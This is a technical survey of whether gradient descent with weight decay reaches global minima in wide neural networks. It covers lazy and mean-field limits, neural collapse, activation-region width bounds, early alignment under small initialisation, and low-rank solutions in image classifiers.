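Nguyen and Pham, among others, have studied mean-field limits in which every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. A proof that training error reaches its minimum in these networks would not settle whether training reaches the global minimum with weight decay. Without weight decay, any solution that fits the data exactly is a global minimum under squared error. With weight decay, training must also find small weights, and some training error remains at the optimum.

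### The lazy limit

Dividing the output of a network with one hidden layer by √m instead of m, and starting with weights of size about 1, gives a different infinite-width limit. Each neuron then contributes about 1/√m to the output. Changing every neuron's weights by about 1/√m is enough to change the output by 1, because the effects add up. In this limit, called the lazy regime, each weight barely moves and the output depends almost linearly on the weight changes.

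Without weight decay, the network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a step that changes the output on one example changes it on another. The fit term is convex in the outputs, and gradient flow can drive the training error to zero if the kernel has no zero eigenvalues on the training set.

Weight decay eventually ends this regime, since it shrinks every weight by a factor of about e over a time of 1/λ. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, worked out what follows for networks with k layers of weights and ReLUs. At infinite width, the output changes at the rate

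df(x)/dt = −e^(−2(k−1)λt)·Σ Θ₀(x, x′)·ℓ′(x′) − kλ·f(x)

where Θ₀ is the kernel at the start, ℓ′(x′) is the derivative of the error on training example x′ with respect to its output, and the sum runs over the training examples. The last term pulls the output towards zero at a constant relative rate. The term that fits the data weakens exponentially, because gradients in a network with two or more layers shrink along with the weights.

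For squared error, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari show that the output on every training example eventually goes to zero, though the network can fit the data well for a long time first. For example, with two layers, λ = 0.01 and a pattern in the data for which the kernel has eigenvalue 10, the network fits the pattern almost completely within half a unit of time, according to the equation, and takes about 335 units to lose half of that fit. A linear model (k = 1) does not lose its fit.

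The result depends on a conjecture about wide networks that researchers have proved for polynomial activation functions and checked numerically for others. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on a small subset of MNIST. It followed the equation until after the training error had reached its minimum, but its output did not then decay to zero as the equation predicts. They attribute the difference to the finite width.

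The decay to zero is consistent with reaching the global minimum. When the output of a network with one hidden layer of width m is divided by √m, the lowest possible penalty for a given nonzero function grows like √m, so at a large enough width the global minimum is the network with all weights at zero. Gradient flow in this limit approaches the output of the global minimum, but that output is zero and therefore useless. At a finite width, a nonzero output can still be optimal.

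Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, explain why adding weight decay does not give the regularised version of the linear model. The usual penalty in that model measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, whereas weight decay measures their distance from zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found that weight decay can stop wide networks from matching the linear model. With a penalty on distance from the starting values, the linear model's objective would remain convex and gradient flow would reach its global minimum.

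Other infinite-width limits allow the features to keep changing. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) describes such a limit for deep networks, with a parameter that controls how much the features change. When this parameter is positive, ReLU networks with weight decay converge to a solution with nonzero output. The equations describe where training converges, which need not be a global minimum.

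Under the 1/√d rule, the lazy regime also describes the deep features model poorly, because the model's features and weights cannot stay close to their starting values.

### Deep networks trained with weight decay

Some theorems cover wide networks with several layers and weight decay. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) analyses complete networks trained by gradient descent on actual inputs to minimise squared error plus weight decay. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples (60,000 for MNIST), and no layer from the third onwards may be wider than the one before it. The network must end with at least two linear layers. The earlier layers must use a smooth activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes the ReLU but allows smooth approximations to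 it. The starting weights must satisfy an inequality, for example by being small in the second layer and large in the others.

Training then has two phases. In a time of order log(1/λ), the regularised loss falls below a bound that for small λ is close to

2λ·(‖θ(0)‖ + r₀)²

where ‖θ(0)‖ is the total length of the starting weights and r₀ is a distance that also depends on them. The proof shows that, in a region around the start, the gradient stays large enough to reduce the loss quickly, and that training reaches the bound before it leaves this region.

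Reaching a regularised loss of order λ is much weaker than reaching the global minimum, whose loss is also of order λ if the network can fit the data. In the deep features model with squared error, the collapsed solution and the graph solution both have losses roughly proportional to λ when λ is small, so both satisfy a bound of order λ if its constant is large enough. The bound of Jacot and colleagues also tends to loosen with width, because adding neurons usually increases the sum of the squared starting weights, while the best solution need not have larger weights.

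The second phase takes time of order 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors. Weight decay balances the linear layers by shrinking the difference between W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} and W_l W_lᵀ exponentially, just as it shrinks the imbalance of a single neuron. When the network fits the data well and its layers are balanced, the features of each class nearly coincide. Examples of one class have nearly the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that the last matrix maps to nearly zero, and balance ensures that the previous layer produces almost nothing in those directions.

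Proving the rest of neural collapse, in which the class means become nearly perpendicular and line up with the last weight matrix, takes further assumptions. The network must have many linear layers, and it must either be close to a global minimum or fit the data closely and remain stable at a large learning rate. Adding linear layers brings the nonzero singular values within each one closer together. For example, if the largest singular value of the product of ten balanced layers is 100 times the smallest nonzero one, the ratio in each layer is only about 1.6. The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

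These results are consistent with the low-rank solutions that Súkeník and colleagues found. With squared error, a linear layer at the end must preserve K dimensions for the network to fit the targets, which rules out low-rank solutions there. But the theorem doesn't determine how many dimensions the class means span in the earlier, nonlinear layers.

Wu and Mondelli do not require balanced layers. Their network has an infinitely wide first hidden layer in the mean-field regime, a second layer of fixed width and a final linear matrix. The activation is smooth and bounded, such as a sigmoid, and both parts of the network have weight decay. Noise keeps the first-layer neurons spread out, and its strength shrinks in proportion to λ.

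They proved that, if a fixed factor multiplying the output is large enough, the regularised loss is at most a constant times λ after a time of order 1/λ. The constant depends on the number of examples and the sizes of the input and the second layer, but not on λ. As in the proof by Jacot and colleagues, training fits the data before the weights move too far from their initial values. The loss then stays low because gradient flow with noise never increases the sum of the regularised loss and the noise term.

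At almost all later times, the gradient for the wide layer is also small. This small gradient and the low training error together imply that examples in the same class have nearly identical features. Wu and Mondelli thus prove a small training error and one part of neural collapse, but they do not prove that training reaches the global minimum of either the regularised loss or the noisy objective.

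*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for deep linear networks with ordinary random starting weights and a finite learning rate. The networks learn to reconstruct signals from a smaller number of measurements when all the signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace. With squared error and a small λ, the global minimum reconstructs the training signals accurately and ignores any part of a measurement that no signal in the subspace could have produced.

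Gradient descent finds a network that nearly has both properties. The reconstruction error first falls exponentially to a level proportional to λ. It may then rise slightly, but it stays of order λ while weight decay removes the network's response to irrelevant parts of the measurements. The theorem covers roughly log(width) / (λ × learning rate) steps and does not establish where training would eventually end. Laus and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm guaranteed to reach the global minimum of this regularised problem.

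Their result improves with width because the bound on the unwanted response falls as a power of the width. But a linear network with squared error can fit the training signals only if it preserves every dimension they span. It therefore has no low-rank alternative like the ones that wide networks fail to find in the deep features model.

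## How much width weight decay demands, and the effect of small initial weights

Chizat and Bach's theorem covers an infinitely wide hidden layer but gives no useful estimate of how many neurons a finite layer needs. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) derives an enormous number for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. Each network performs regression with a single output and trains on squared error.

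The argument mostly concerns which training examples each neuron responds to, and that part should work equally well for a two-class classifier with one output and cross-entropy loss. With one output per class, two neurons that respond to the same examples can change the class scores in different directions, so they cannot always merge into one. The widths below therefore do not transfer directly to classifiers with many classes.

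### Activation regions

A ReLU neuron outputs zero on some training examples and responds linearly to the rest. The set of examples it responds to, together with the sign of its output weight, is its activation pattern. For n examples in d dimensions, with no special alignment between them, the number of possible patterns is

4·(C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten examples in three dimensions allow 4·(1 + 9 + 36) = 184 patterns. When there are many more examples than dimensions, the number grows like n^(d−1), which is slower than n^d. It never exceeds 2^(n+1).

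An activation region is the set of all weights that give each of the m neurons a particular pattern. The weights can take infinitely many values, but there are only finitely many regions, and within each one the problem becomes convex. To see this, replace the weights of neuron i by the single vector βᵢ = aᵢwᵢ. A balanced neuron has a² + ‖w‖² = 2‖β‖, so with the fit term averaged over examples and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², the regularised loss is

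(1/n)·Σₖ (Σᵢ Aᵢₖ βᵢ·xₖ − yₖ)² + 2λ·Σᵢ ‖βᵢ‖

where Aᵢₖ is 1 if neuron i responds to example k and 0 otherwise. Both terms are convex in the β vectors, and the conditions that keep each neuron in its pattern are linear. Within a region, gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck above the region's own lowest value. That value may still be higher than the global minimum, if the region lacks a pattern that the best solution needs.

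Including one β vector for every possible pattern gives a larger convex problem, whose solution is the global minimum for any sufficiently wide network. Earlier work showed that some global minimum uses at most n + 1 nonzero neurons, all with different patterns.

### Collecting the right patterns

Suppose a region contains all the patterns that this global minimum uses. Neurons with those patterns can then take the optimal weights, and the weights of any leftover neurons can be set to zero, which is a limiting case of every pattern. The region therefore contains a global minimum, and it has no spurious minima because the problem inside it is convex.

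Picking a region at random amounts to drawing m patterns at random, with repetition, from the q possible ones. This is the coupon collector problem of how many packets someone must buy to get every card they want. A particular pattern is missing after m draws with probability at most e^(−m/q), so the chance that at least one of n + 1 patterns is missing is at most (n + 1)·e^(−m/q). A width of m = q·log((n + 1)/ε) makes this chance at most ε.

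Boursier and colleagues conclude that almost all regions contain a global minimum and no spurious minimum once the width reaches the order of min(n^d, 2^n), up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every positive λ and in the limit of very weak weight decay, where the goal is to fit the data exactly with the smallest weights.

Without weight decay, far fewer neurons are enough to make bad local minima rare. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) showed that most regions have no bad local minima in mildly over-parameterised networks, those with width of order n/d. The table compares n/d with the width that the coupon argument requires for 95 per cent of regions.

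| Examples n | Dimensions d | n/d | Possible patterns | Width for 95% of regions, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 184 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2,048 | about 11,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 33 | 19,804 | about 150,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | about 8 × 10¹² | about 6 × 10¹³ |

Weight decay increases the required width because it leaves fewer global minima, although a penalty usually makes a problem more convex. Without a penalty, every set of weights that fits the data is a global minimum. Fitting n examples imposes n equations, and m neurons have about m·d weights, so a width of order n/d provides enough freedom to satisfy them. If the outputs on the n examples can all be adjusted independently, the gradient of the fit term vanishes only where every error is zero. With weight decay, only the solutions with the best balance of fit and size are global minima. There may be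 just one such function, and it requires particular patterns.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with weight decay passes close to weights with zero training error in smooth networks with many layers. The result is about fitting the data, not about the regularised loss. They assume that a set of zero-error weights separates the starting point from the area around the origin, so training has to cross this set as the weights shrink. This assumption is demanding because, just as a curve cannot divide a room in two, the set of weights that fit two or more independent numbers is usually too thin to separate the two regions.

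The theorem on regions is also limited because it counts all regions equally, although random starting weights land in large regions more often than in small ones. Boursier and colleagues checked this numerically with λ = 0.01 and labels generated by a random network with ten neurons. For each of five datasets, they sampled 100 regions and solved the convex problem in each. The fraction of regions with a global minimum approached 1 only when the width exceeded the number of patterns. Sampling regions through Gaussian starting weights gave similar results.

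Below that width, at most about a tenth of the regions had a spurious minimum. Many regions had neither a spurious nor a global minimum, because their lowest point lay on a border that training could cross into a neighbouring region. On these datasets, a network that starts in a region without a global minimum may still reach one. With many more examples, the fraction of spurious minima fell towards zero even in narrow networks. Boursier and colleagues attribute this to the simple, noise-free labels.

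### Perpendicular inputs

Some datasets do require exponential width. Boursier and colleagues prove this for inputs that are all perpendicular to each other, which is possible only with at least as many dimensions as examples.

If λ is small enough, every global minimum then has one neuron that responds to all the positively labeled examples and another that responds to all the negatively labeled ones. Sharing a neuron across examples reduces the total length of the β vectors. For example, outputting 1 on each of 20 perpendicular inputs of length 1 takes a total length of 20 with a separate neuron for each input, but only √20, or about 4.5, with one shared neuron.

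Gradient flow cannot create the shared neuron if it is missing at the start. A neuron responds to example k only when w·xₖ is positive, and the other examples cannot change w·xₖ because their gradients are perpendicular to xₖ. If w·xₖ starts negative, the neuron gets no gradient from example k, and weight decay only moves w·xₖ towards zero. If w·xₖ starts positive, it cannot become negative. Each neuron therefore responds to the same examples throughout training.

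Suppose a network of width 1,000 is trained on 20 positive and 20 negative examples. Each randomly initialised neuron responds to each example with probability one half, independently across examples, so it responds to all 20 positive examples with probability 1/2^20. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 neurons does so is at most 1000/2^20, or about 0.00095. Gradient flow therefore fails to reach the global minimum with probability at least 0.999. The network also needs a neuron that responds to all 20 negative examples, and the probability that it starts with both kinds of neuron is below one in a million.

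The initialisation scale doesn't affect this result. A network would need about a million neurons to have a reasonable chance with 40 examples, and about 10^30 with 200. For a fixed dataset, the obstacle disappears as the width goes to infinity, which agrees with Chizat and Bach's theorem. Fitting the data requires much less width. Boursier and colleagues cite a result that, without weight decay, a width of order log n is enough for gradient flow to fit perpendicular inputs exactly.

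However, a solution that misses the global minimum may not be much worse. In the example, about 500 neurons have positive output weights, and about three of these respond to at least 16 of the 20 positive examples. One of them can fit 16 examples with a β vector of length 4, and another neuron can fit the remaining four with length 2. The total of 6 is about a third more than the optimal 4.5. The network can represent this solution, but the calculation doesn't show that gradient flow finds it. Boursier and colleagues don't determine the size of the gap but suspect that it is often small.

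### One neuron where three would be better

Even a network with all the necessary patterns can miss the global minimum if its initial weights are small. Boursier and colleagues show this for any d ≥ 3 with a dataset of d examples in d dimensions. The labels come from a single "teacher" neuron with input weights v of length 1, and every input lies within 45 degrees of v. One ReLU neuron can therefore fit the data perfectly, with squared weights that sum to 2.

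Two neurons can fit the same data with slightly smaller weights. We can shorten v by subtracting a small vector perpendicular to every input except one, which changes the output on that example alone. A second, very short neuron then restores the missing output. It can be this short because it can point away from a neighbouring input, where the ReLU sets its output to zero. At the reference directions used in the proof, this split lowers the sum of squared weights from 2 to about 1.98.

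Boursier and colleagues prove that small initial weights nevertheless lead to the single-neuron solution. Each neuron starts in a random direction with input weights of length α and an output weight of α or −α. If α is small enough, and λ is small enough relative to α, gradient flow ends at a network in which all active neurons point the same way. This network is not a global minimum for any width of two or more. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, where m is the width, which is 94 per cent at a width of ten. The bound allows for the chance that no neuron starts with both a positive output weight and a response to some example.

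In the first phase of training, the neurons turn but remain tiny. Let u be the direction of a neuron's input weights, s the sign of its output weight and g the combined pull of the errors on the examples it responds to. Then

du/dt = s·(g − (u·g)·u)

Neither the neuron's size nor λ appears in this equation. Weight decay shrinks a neuron along its own direction, so it cannot stop the neuron from turning. Growing from size α to size 1 takes a time of order log(1/α), so a neuron has ample time to turn when α is small. Because the network's output is still almost zero, the errors nearly equal the labels, and all the useful neurons turn towards the same vector, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. The other neurons stop responding to any example.

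In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow together and turn towards v. This happens too quickly for weight decay to have much effect, and by the end the network is close to the teacher.

In the last phase, weight decay removes the inactive neurons and adjusts the length and direction of the others until the penalty and the training error balance. The remaining error is of order λ². By this phase, no neuron points in the direction needed for the split with the smaller penalty.

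In a wide network, the end point is usually a saddle rather than a spurious local minimum. It almost always contains neurons that have shrunk to zero, and giving one of them small weights in the right direction would lower the regularised loss. Gradient flow does not do this because a neuron that responds to no example receives no gradient from the fit term.

The order in which the width and the initialisation scale α go to their limits matters. How small α must be depends on the random starting neurons. For example, a neuron with a negative output weight that starts almost exactly along the common direction turns away from it very slowly, so α must be smaller to leave enough time for it to turn. A wider layer is likely to contain neurons even closer to that direction. The proof also requires the combined output of all m neurons to stay small during the first phase, although each neuron's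 starting weights do not shrink with the width. The theorem therefore fixes the width first and then makes α small enough. If the width goes to infinity at a fixed α, the theorem no longer applies and training may reach a different solution.

Boursier and colleagues tested the effect of initialisation scale in networks of width 100 with λ = 10^(−5), running each setting five times. Five examples in five dimensions give only 64 patterns, fewer than the networks' width. Training fitted the data almost perfectly at every scale, with a mean squared error of around 10^(−8).

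With large initial weights, the effective rank of the hidden weights stayed at 5 during the thousand or so steps the network took to fit the data, and fell only after about ten million steps. The delay matches the strength of weight decay. At the learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks an unused weight by two parts in ten million, so shrinking it by a factor of e takes five million steps. These runs ended with three neuron directions, the same number as the global minimum, and the same patterns.

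With small initial weights, the effective rank fell within the first thousand steps, and the runs ended with a single direction and a larger sum of squared weights. The change between the two outcomes was fairly sharp. At α = 1/16, three of the five runs ended with three directions and the other two ended with two. At α = 1/64, two runs ended with two directions and the other three ended with one.

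In the deep features model, lower-rank solutions often have lower regularised loss, and wide networks miss them because they keep too many dimensions. In the present setting, small initial weights instead leave the network with too few directions. Reducing the initialisation scale is therefore not a general way to reach the global minimum, even though it favours low rank in both settings.

### Gaps in an infinitely wide layer

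Practical experience had already suggested that a very wide layer can lack the neurons it needs. In *Regression as Classification*, Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 250 points from a curve that nine neurons can produce. The curve has two large triangular peaks and two small ones. They also divided the range of the labels into 50 bins and trained a classifier with 500 hidden neurons to predict each label's bin.

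The regression network's average error on new points was 0.046 over 30 random starts, compared with 0.012 for the classifier, and even the worst classifier beat the best regression network. The worst regression network missed the small peaks, and few of its neurons changed slope near them. Stewart and colleagues concluded that even simple problems may need extreme widths before the infinite-width guarantee applies. But they stopped training after 1,000 steps without improvement, so some runs may still have been making very slow progress. Networks with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 250 neurons, did not have this problem.

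Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that such a failure can be permanent, even at infinite width. Their example has three training points and no weight decay. The points could be at −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons with biases can fit this V shape exactly. But if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow ends at the best straight line, which here is flat at 0.7 and misses the middle label by 0.6.

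The cause is again early alignment. All neurons that have positive output weights and respond to at least one training point turn toward the same direction, where they respond to all three points. They then behave together like a single neuron, which can only fit a straight line to the training points. A neuron with a positive output weight that responded only to the rightmost point would reduce the error, but none remains. Adding any neuron with a negative output weight to the line would increase the error.

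The starting weights in this example shrink like 1/√m, as in the mean-field regime, and the initialisation scale below which training fails does not depend on the width. The result therefore also holds when the width goes to infinity first, unlike the theorem with weight decay. But width doesn't cause the failure, since narrow networks with equally small starting weights fail in the same way.

This does not contradict Chizat and Bach's theorem, which requires smooth neurons. Their proof relies on the layer's neurons covering all directions, and a layer of ReLUs trained on a finite dataset can lose that coverage. A neuron that responds to none of the examples stays where it is, while a neuron that responds to one of them, however weakly, turns at a speed that doesn't shrink with the strength of the response, because the slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Neighbouring neurons on either side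 of the border between these two cases therefore move apart at once and leave a gap in the coverage.

With a smooth activation function, neurons would move more slowly the closer they were to the border, so no gap would open. Wojtowytsch's theorem allows ReLUs but requires a continuous population of inputs. A neuron near such a border then responds to very few inputs, so it also moves slowly. The two theorems therefore rule out the failure through conditions that look like technicalities.

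The failure also depends on the activation function and the initial weights. With leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, gradient flow fits the three points if the network is infinitely wide. It also fits them if some output weights start out smaller than the input weights, because those output weights can change sign during alignment. Boursier and Flammarion expect gradient flow to fail on slightly more complicated datasets even with these changes. In one of their experiments with such unequal starting weights, the trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons, but fitting the data required eight.

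They leave open whether classifiers can fail in this way, but they think so. Early alignment also occurs under cross-entropy, and a classifier, like a regression network, needs neurons in the right directions.

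## Experiments on trained image classifiers

In a real classifier, earlier layers have to compute the features that the deep features model leaves free, so low-rank solutions may not appear. Súkeník and colleagues tested whether they do, using networks made of two parts. The backbone, a residual network called ResNet-20, converts an image into a feature vector, which corresponds to the model's free features. The head, a stack of fully connected layers without residual connections, converts that vector into class scores and corresponds to the model's weight layers.

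Garrod and Keating use the same design, as do Garrod and colleagues. All three papers use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, but they differ in what they penalise. Some runs penalise only the features and the head, as the model does, while others apply ordinary weight decay to every weight. The width sweep on images has no penalty.

### Penalising only the features and the head

Súkeník and colleagues trained a network with a four-layer head of width 64 on CIFAR-10, using squared error. They set λ to 0.005 for the weight matrices of the head and to 0.000005 for the features, and left the backbone unpenalised. The value for the features is so small because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If all the images in a class share one feature vector, its squared length is counted 5,000 times, as if λ were 0.025.

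With this penalty, the model's formulas also apply to the network, because the regularised loss depends only on the features and the head, and the backbone can only restrict which features are possible. A collapsed solution of the network therefore cannot have a lower regularised loss than the model's best collapsed solution. At these settings, the formulas give a regularised loss of about 0.170 for the model's best collapsed solution and about 0.14 for the graph solution.

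The networks consistently ended below the collapsed value. Across five runs, images of the same class had nearly identical features, but the class means spanned only five or six dimensions instead of ten. Within each run, all the intermediate layers had the same rank, as in the model, and gradient descent again found the graph solution. Stronger weight decay clearly lowered the rank. Higher learning rates also tended to lower it, but that trend is based on only two runs per setting.

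Garrod and Keating ran similar experiments with cross-entropy. Their first networks had a linear head with three layers of width 64. They set λ to 0.005 for the weights and 0.000001 for the features, and reduced MNIST to 5,000 images per class to match CIFAR-10. If all 5,000 images in a class share a feature vector, the total penalty on that vector is 5,000 × 0.000001 = 0.005, the same as for the weights, so the network corresponds to the linear model with one example per class and λ = 0.005.

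For these settings, the formulas give a regularised loss of about 0.242 for the best collapsed solution and 0.192 for the paired one. Training again ended with a lower loss than the collapsed solution. The trained solution had four singular values above 10^(−6) on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, compared with nine for the collapsed solution and five for the paired one. Four-layer ReLU heads also ended at low-rank solutions with a lower loss than collapse on both datasets.

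Collapse would have been a local minimum in the linear model. For ten classes and L = 3, this holds when the correct class's score leads the others by more than 5, and in the best collapsed solution it leads by about 6.2. Gradient descent could have got stuck at the collapsed solution but reached a better one.

Garrod and Keating mostly show one run per setting. They consider this sufficient because they aim to show that collapse is not optimal, and a single run with a lower loss than every collapsed solution proves it. But the claim about width concerns how often training would end at collapse, which one run per setting doesn't show.

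### Ordinary weight decay

Súkeník and colleagues also trained networks with five-layer heads and ordinary weight decay, five times on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.08 and a learning rate of 0.005, the class means in the third layer of the head had a rank of 8 or 9 instead of 10. On MNIST, with λ = 0.04 and a learning rate of 0.01, the rank was between 5 and 7. One MNIST run ended at the graph solution, even though the training procedure did not penalise the features directly.

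These values of λ are very high. Papyan and colleagues used 0.0005 on both datasets when they discovered neural collapse, so if the two papers define λ the same way, the weight decay here was 160 times as strong on CIFAR-10 and 80 times as strong on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the class means lost rank only when weight decay was high. On MNIST, Súkeník and colleagues found that low-rank solutions were easy to reach and collapse was difficult, and the rank depended heavily on λ. They attribute the contrast between the datasets to the tasks' different levels of difficulty.

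The rank also varied between layers, unlike in the runs that penalised the features. The effective ranks in the five layers of the CIFAR-10 head were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73. Súkeník and colleagues call this a rank bottleneck, because the middle layer comes closest to a truly low-rank matrix. The learning rate no longer had a clear relation to rank, because training diverged when the rate was too large.

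Garrod and Keating also trained networks with weight decay on every weight, using a three-layer head of width 64, λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. On both datasets, the features in the head had low rank and the average scores of the classes did not form a simplex. They approximated full gradient descent with batches of 10,000 images, and report that other batch sizes also led to low rank when weight decay was strong.

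These results are weaker evidence about global optimality than the runs that penalise the features, because there is no formula for the best collapsed solution. Its penalty would depend on the smallest backbone weights that can map all 5,000 images of each class to a single point, with the ten points perpendicular. The low-rank solution needs different backbone weights, which could be larger or smaller. Súkeník and colleagues say only that collapse is "likely not even optimal" in the settings where they found low-rank solutions.

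The experiments also don't show why some runs keep full rank. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 with moderate weight decay keeps all ten dimensions, gradient descent may have missed a better solution, as it does in the model. Alternatively, the full-rank solution may be the best one for that network, for example because low rank might allow smaller weights in the head but require larger ones in the backbone.

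### Wider and deeper heads

Súkeník and colleagues did not find a clear effect of width on real images. They warn that varying the width "can lead to unexpected results" because it changes how the network's parameters are divided between the head and the backbone. The ResNet-20 backbone has about 270,000 parameters. A four-layer head adds about 13,000 at width 64 but about 790,000 at width 512, so the wider head contains most of the network's parameters. Any change in rank could come from that shift.

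Garrod and colleagues measured the effect of width in image classifiers, but without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. They attached three-layer ReLU heads with widths between 50 and 200 to a ResNet-20 and trained five networks at each width. They then averaged the scores of the images in each class and computed the effective rank of the resulting matrix. This rank generally rose with width on both datasets.

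They also kept the width at 50 and varied the number of layers in the head from one to eight. With a single layer, the effective rank was close to 9, the value for collapse under cross-entropy. It fell as they added layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Both trends were in the same direction as in the linear model, although these heads contained ReLUs and the backbone computed the features from images.

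It is also hard to separate the effects of head and backbone in this width sweep. Going from 50 to 200 neurons multiplies the number of weights in a three-layer head by about 15. Training was also shorter than in the model's width sweep, which ran for 200,000 steps. With batches of 10,000 images, the 4,000 passes through MNIST amount to 20,000 steps and the 5,000 passes through CIFAR-10 to 25,000. The networks classified nearly all their training images correctly early on, but their ranks may still have been changing slowly when training ended.

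This sweep, like the model's sweep without weight decay, cannot show that wider networks end further above a global minimum, but it does support the theory that wide random networks initially move towards collapse. Testing the claim about global minima would require weight decay, a fixed backbone and a record of the regularised loss at each width. The penalty on features and head would suit this test best, because the loss of the collapsed solution can be calculated from the model.

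### Rank and accuracy on new images

A lower regularised loss doesn't guarantee better classification of new images. Low-rank solutions make predictions more confident by producing larger scores, but they separate the classes by smaller angles, so Garrod and colleagues suspect that these solutions may overfit more than collapsed ones.

To test this, Garrod and colleagues compared effective rank with performance on new images across 45 MNIST models from the width and depth sweeps. Models with lower effective rank generally did worse. However, a randomly initialised network can have a high effective rank and still generalise badly, and collapsed solutions, which they also describe as having low rank, generalised best of all the solutions they observed. They conclude that generalisation gets worse because training lowers the rank at the expense of the margin, not because low rank is harmful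 in itself.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of rank, because changing the rank meant changing the network's width or depth. The 45 models cover only nine combinations of width and depth, with five models for each. A head with many plain layers may generalise worse for reasons unrelated to its rank. Isolating the effect would require comparing solutions of different rank from networks with the same architecture, which is possible in principle because identical settings sometimes lead to different ranks.

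Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found the opposite, that lower rank was associated with slightly better accuracy. They studied stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of training examples instead of the full set. Their explanation for low rank relies on these batches and doesn't involve the number of classes.

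In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the contribution of every earlier step. After long training, the weight matrix is therefore close to a sum of recent updates. With learning rate μ and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², its distance from some matrix of rank at most

B·log(2/ε)/(2μλ)

is no more than a fraction ε of its size, provided the size of the matrix settles down. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower this bound.

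The bound is usually loose. In one of their tests, with a width of 10,000, B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, it is about 7,100 for ε = 0.3. Garrod and Keating's runs with ordinary weight decay use batches of 10,000 images, which puts the bound at around a billion, while the layers have only 64 neurons. Small batches therefore cannot explain the low rank in those heads.

Galanti and colleagues confirmed the predicted trends on CIFAR-10 with several architectures, including ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections. They changed one setting at a time and measured the average rank of the weight matrices. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay each led to lower rank. Without weight decay, the batch size made little difference. This fits the explanation, because the contributions of early updates to the weights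 then never shrink.

Galanti and colleagues then compared ResNet-18 models that all fitted the training images perfectly but were trained with different batch sizes. As the batches got smaller, the rank fell and accuracy on new images rose steadily. But smaller batches also make the gradients noisier and give the network more steps per pass through the data, and either of these might improve accuracy regardless of rank. They describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

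Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect low rank to help networks generalize. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output, trained with squared error and weight decay. A hidden weight matrix of very low rank takes fewer numbers to describe, which tightens their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. For m neurons and n inputs, the bound shrinks from order √(mn) to order √(m + n), with the other factors unchanged. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, it becomes about ten times smaller.

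The proof that training produces such a matrix relies on a strong assumption, that the gradient of the regularised loss is nearly zero on every possible batch, not just on the whole training set. If the gradient were exactly zero on every batch, with the same weight decay throughout, swapping one example in a batch for another would leave it unchanged, so every example would have to make the same contribution to the gradient for the hidden weights. But each example's contribution is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of its input. Two inputs that point in different directions can therefore make the same contribution only if both contributions are zero, in which case the hidden weights are zero as well.

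If the gradients are merely small, the theorem implies that the hidden weight matrix is close to a matrix of rank one. For a training set with two perpendicular inputs, a short calculation shows that the permitted distance is at least 40 per cent of the matrix's size. The theorem is therefore of little use for a network that has learned from varied inputs. Chen and colleagues also report experiments in which low rank appeared only with weight decay and accompanied better generalisation, so the association may hold even where the proof is uninformative.

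### Merging networks

Low rank may also make networks easier to compress or combine. Galanti and colleagues cite several studies where replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) studied merging two networks trained on different tasks by adding their weights.

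The networks had two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 100 neurons, and were trained on artificial tasks. When the inputs of one task were perpendicular to those of the other, the merged network did almost as well on both tasks as the separate networks. It did badly when the tasks had the same kind of inputs, or when weight decay was too weak. Experiments with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gave similar results.

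Weight decay helps here because it nearly erases the random starting weights. With a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001, it shrinks them by a factor of about 20,000 over 100,000 steps. In the first layer, each neuron's remaining weights are a combination of the training inputs from its own task. These weights give zero when applied to a perpendicular input from the other task, so adding them doesn't change the layer's output for that input.

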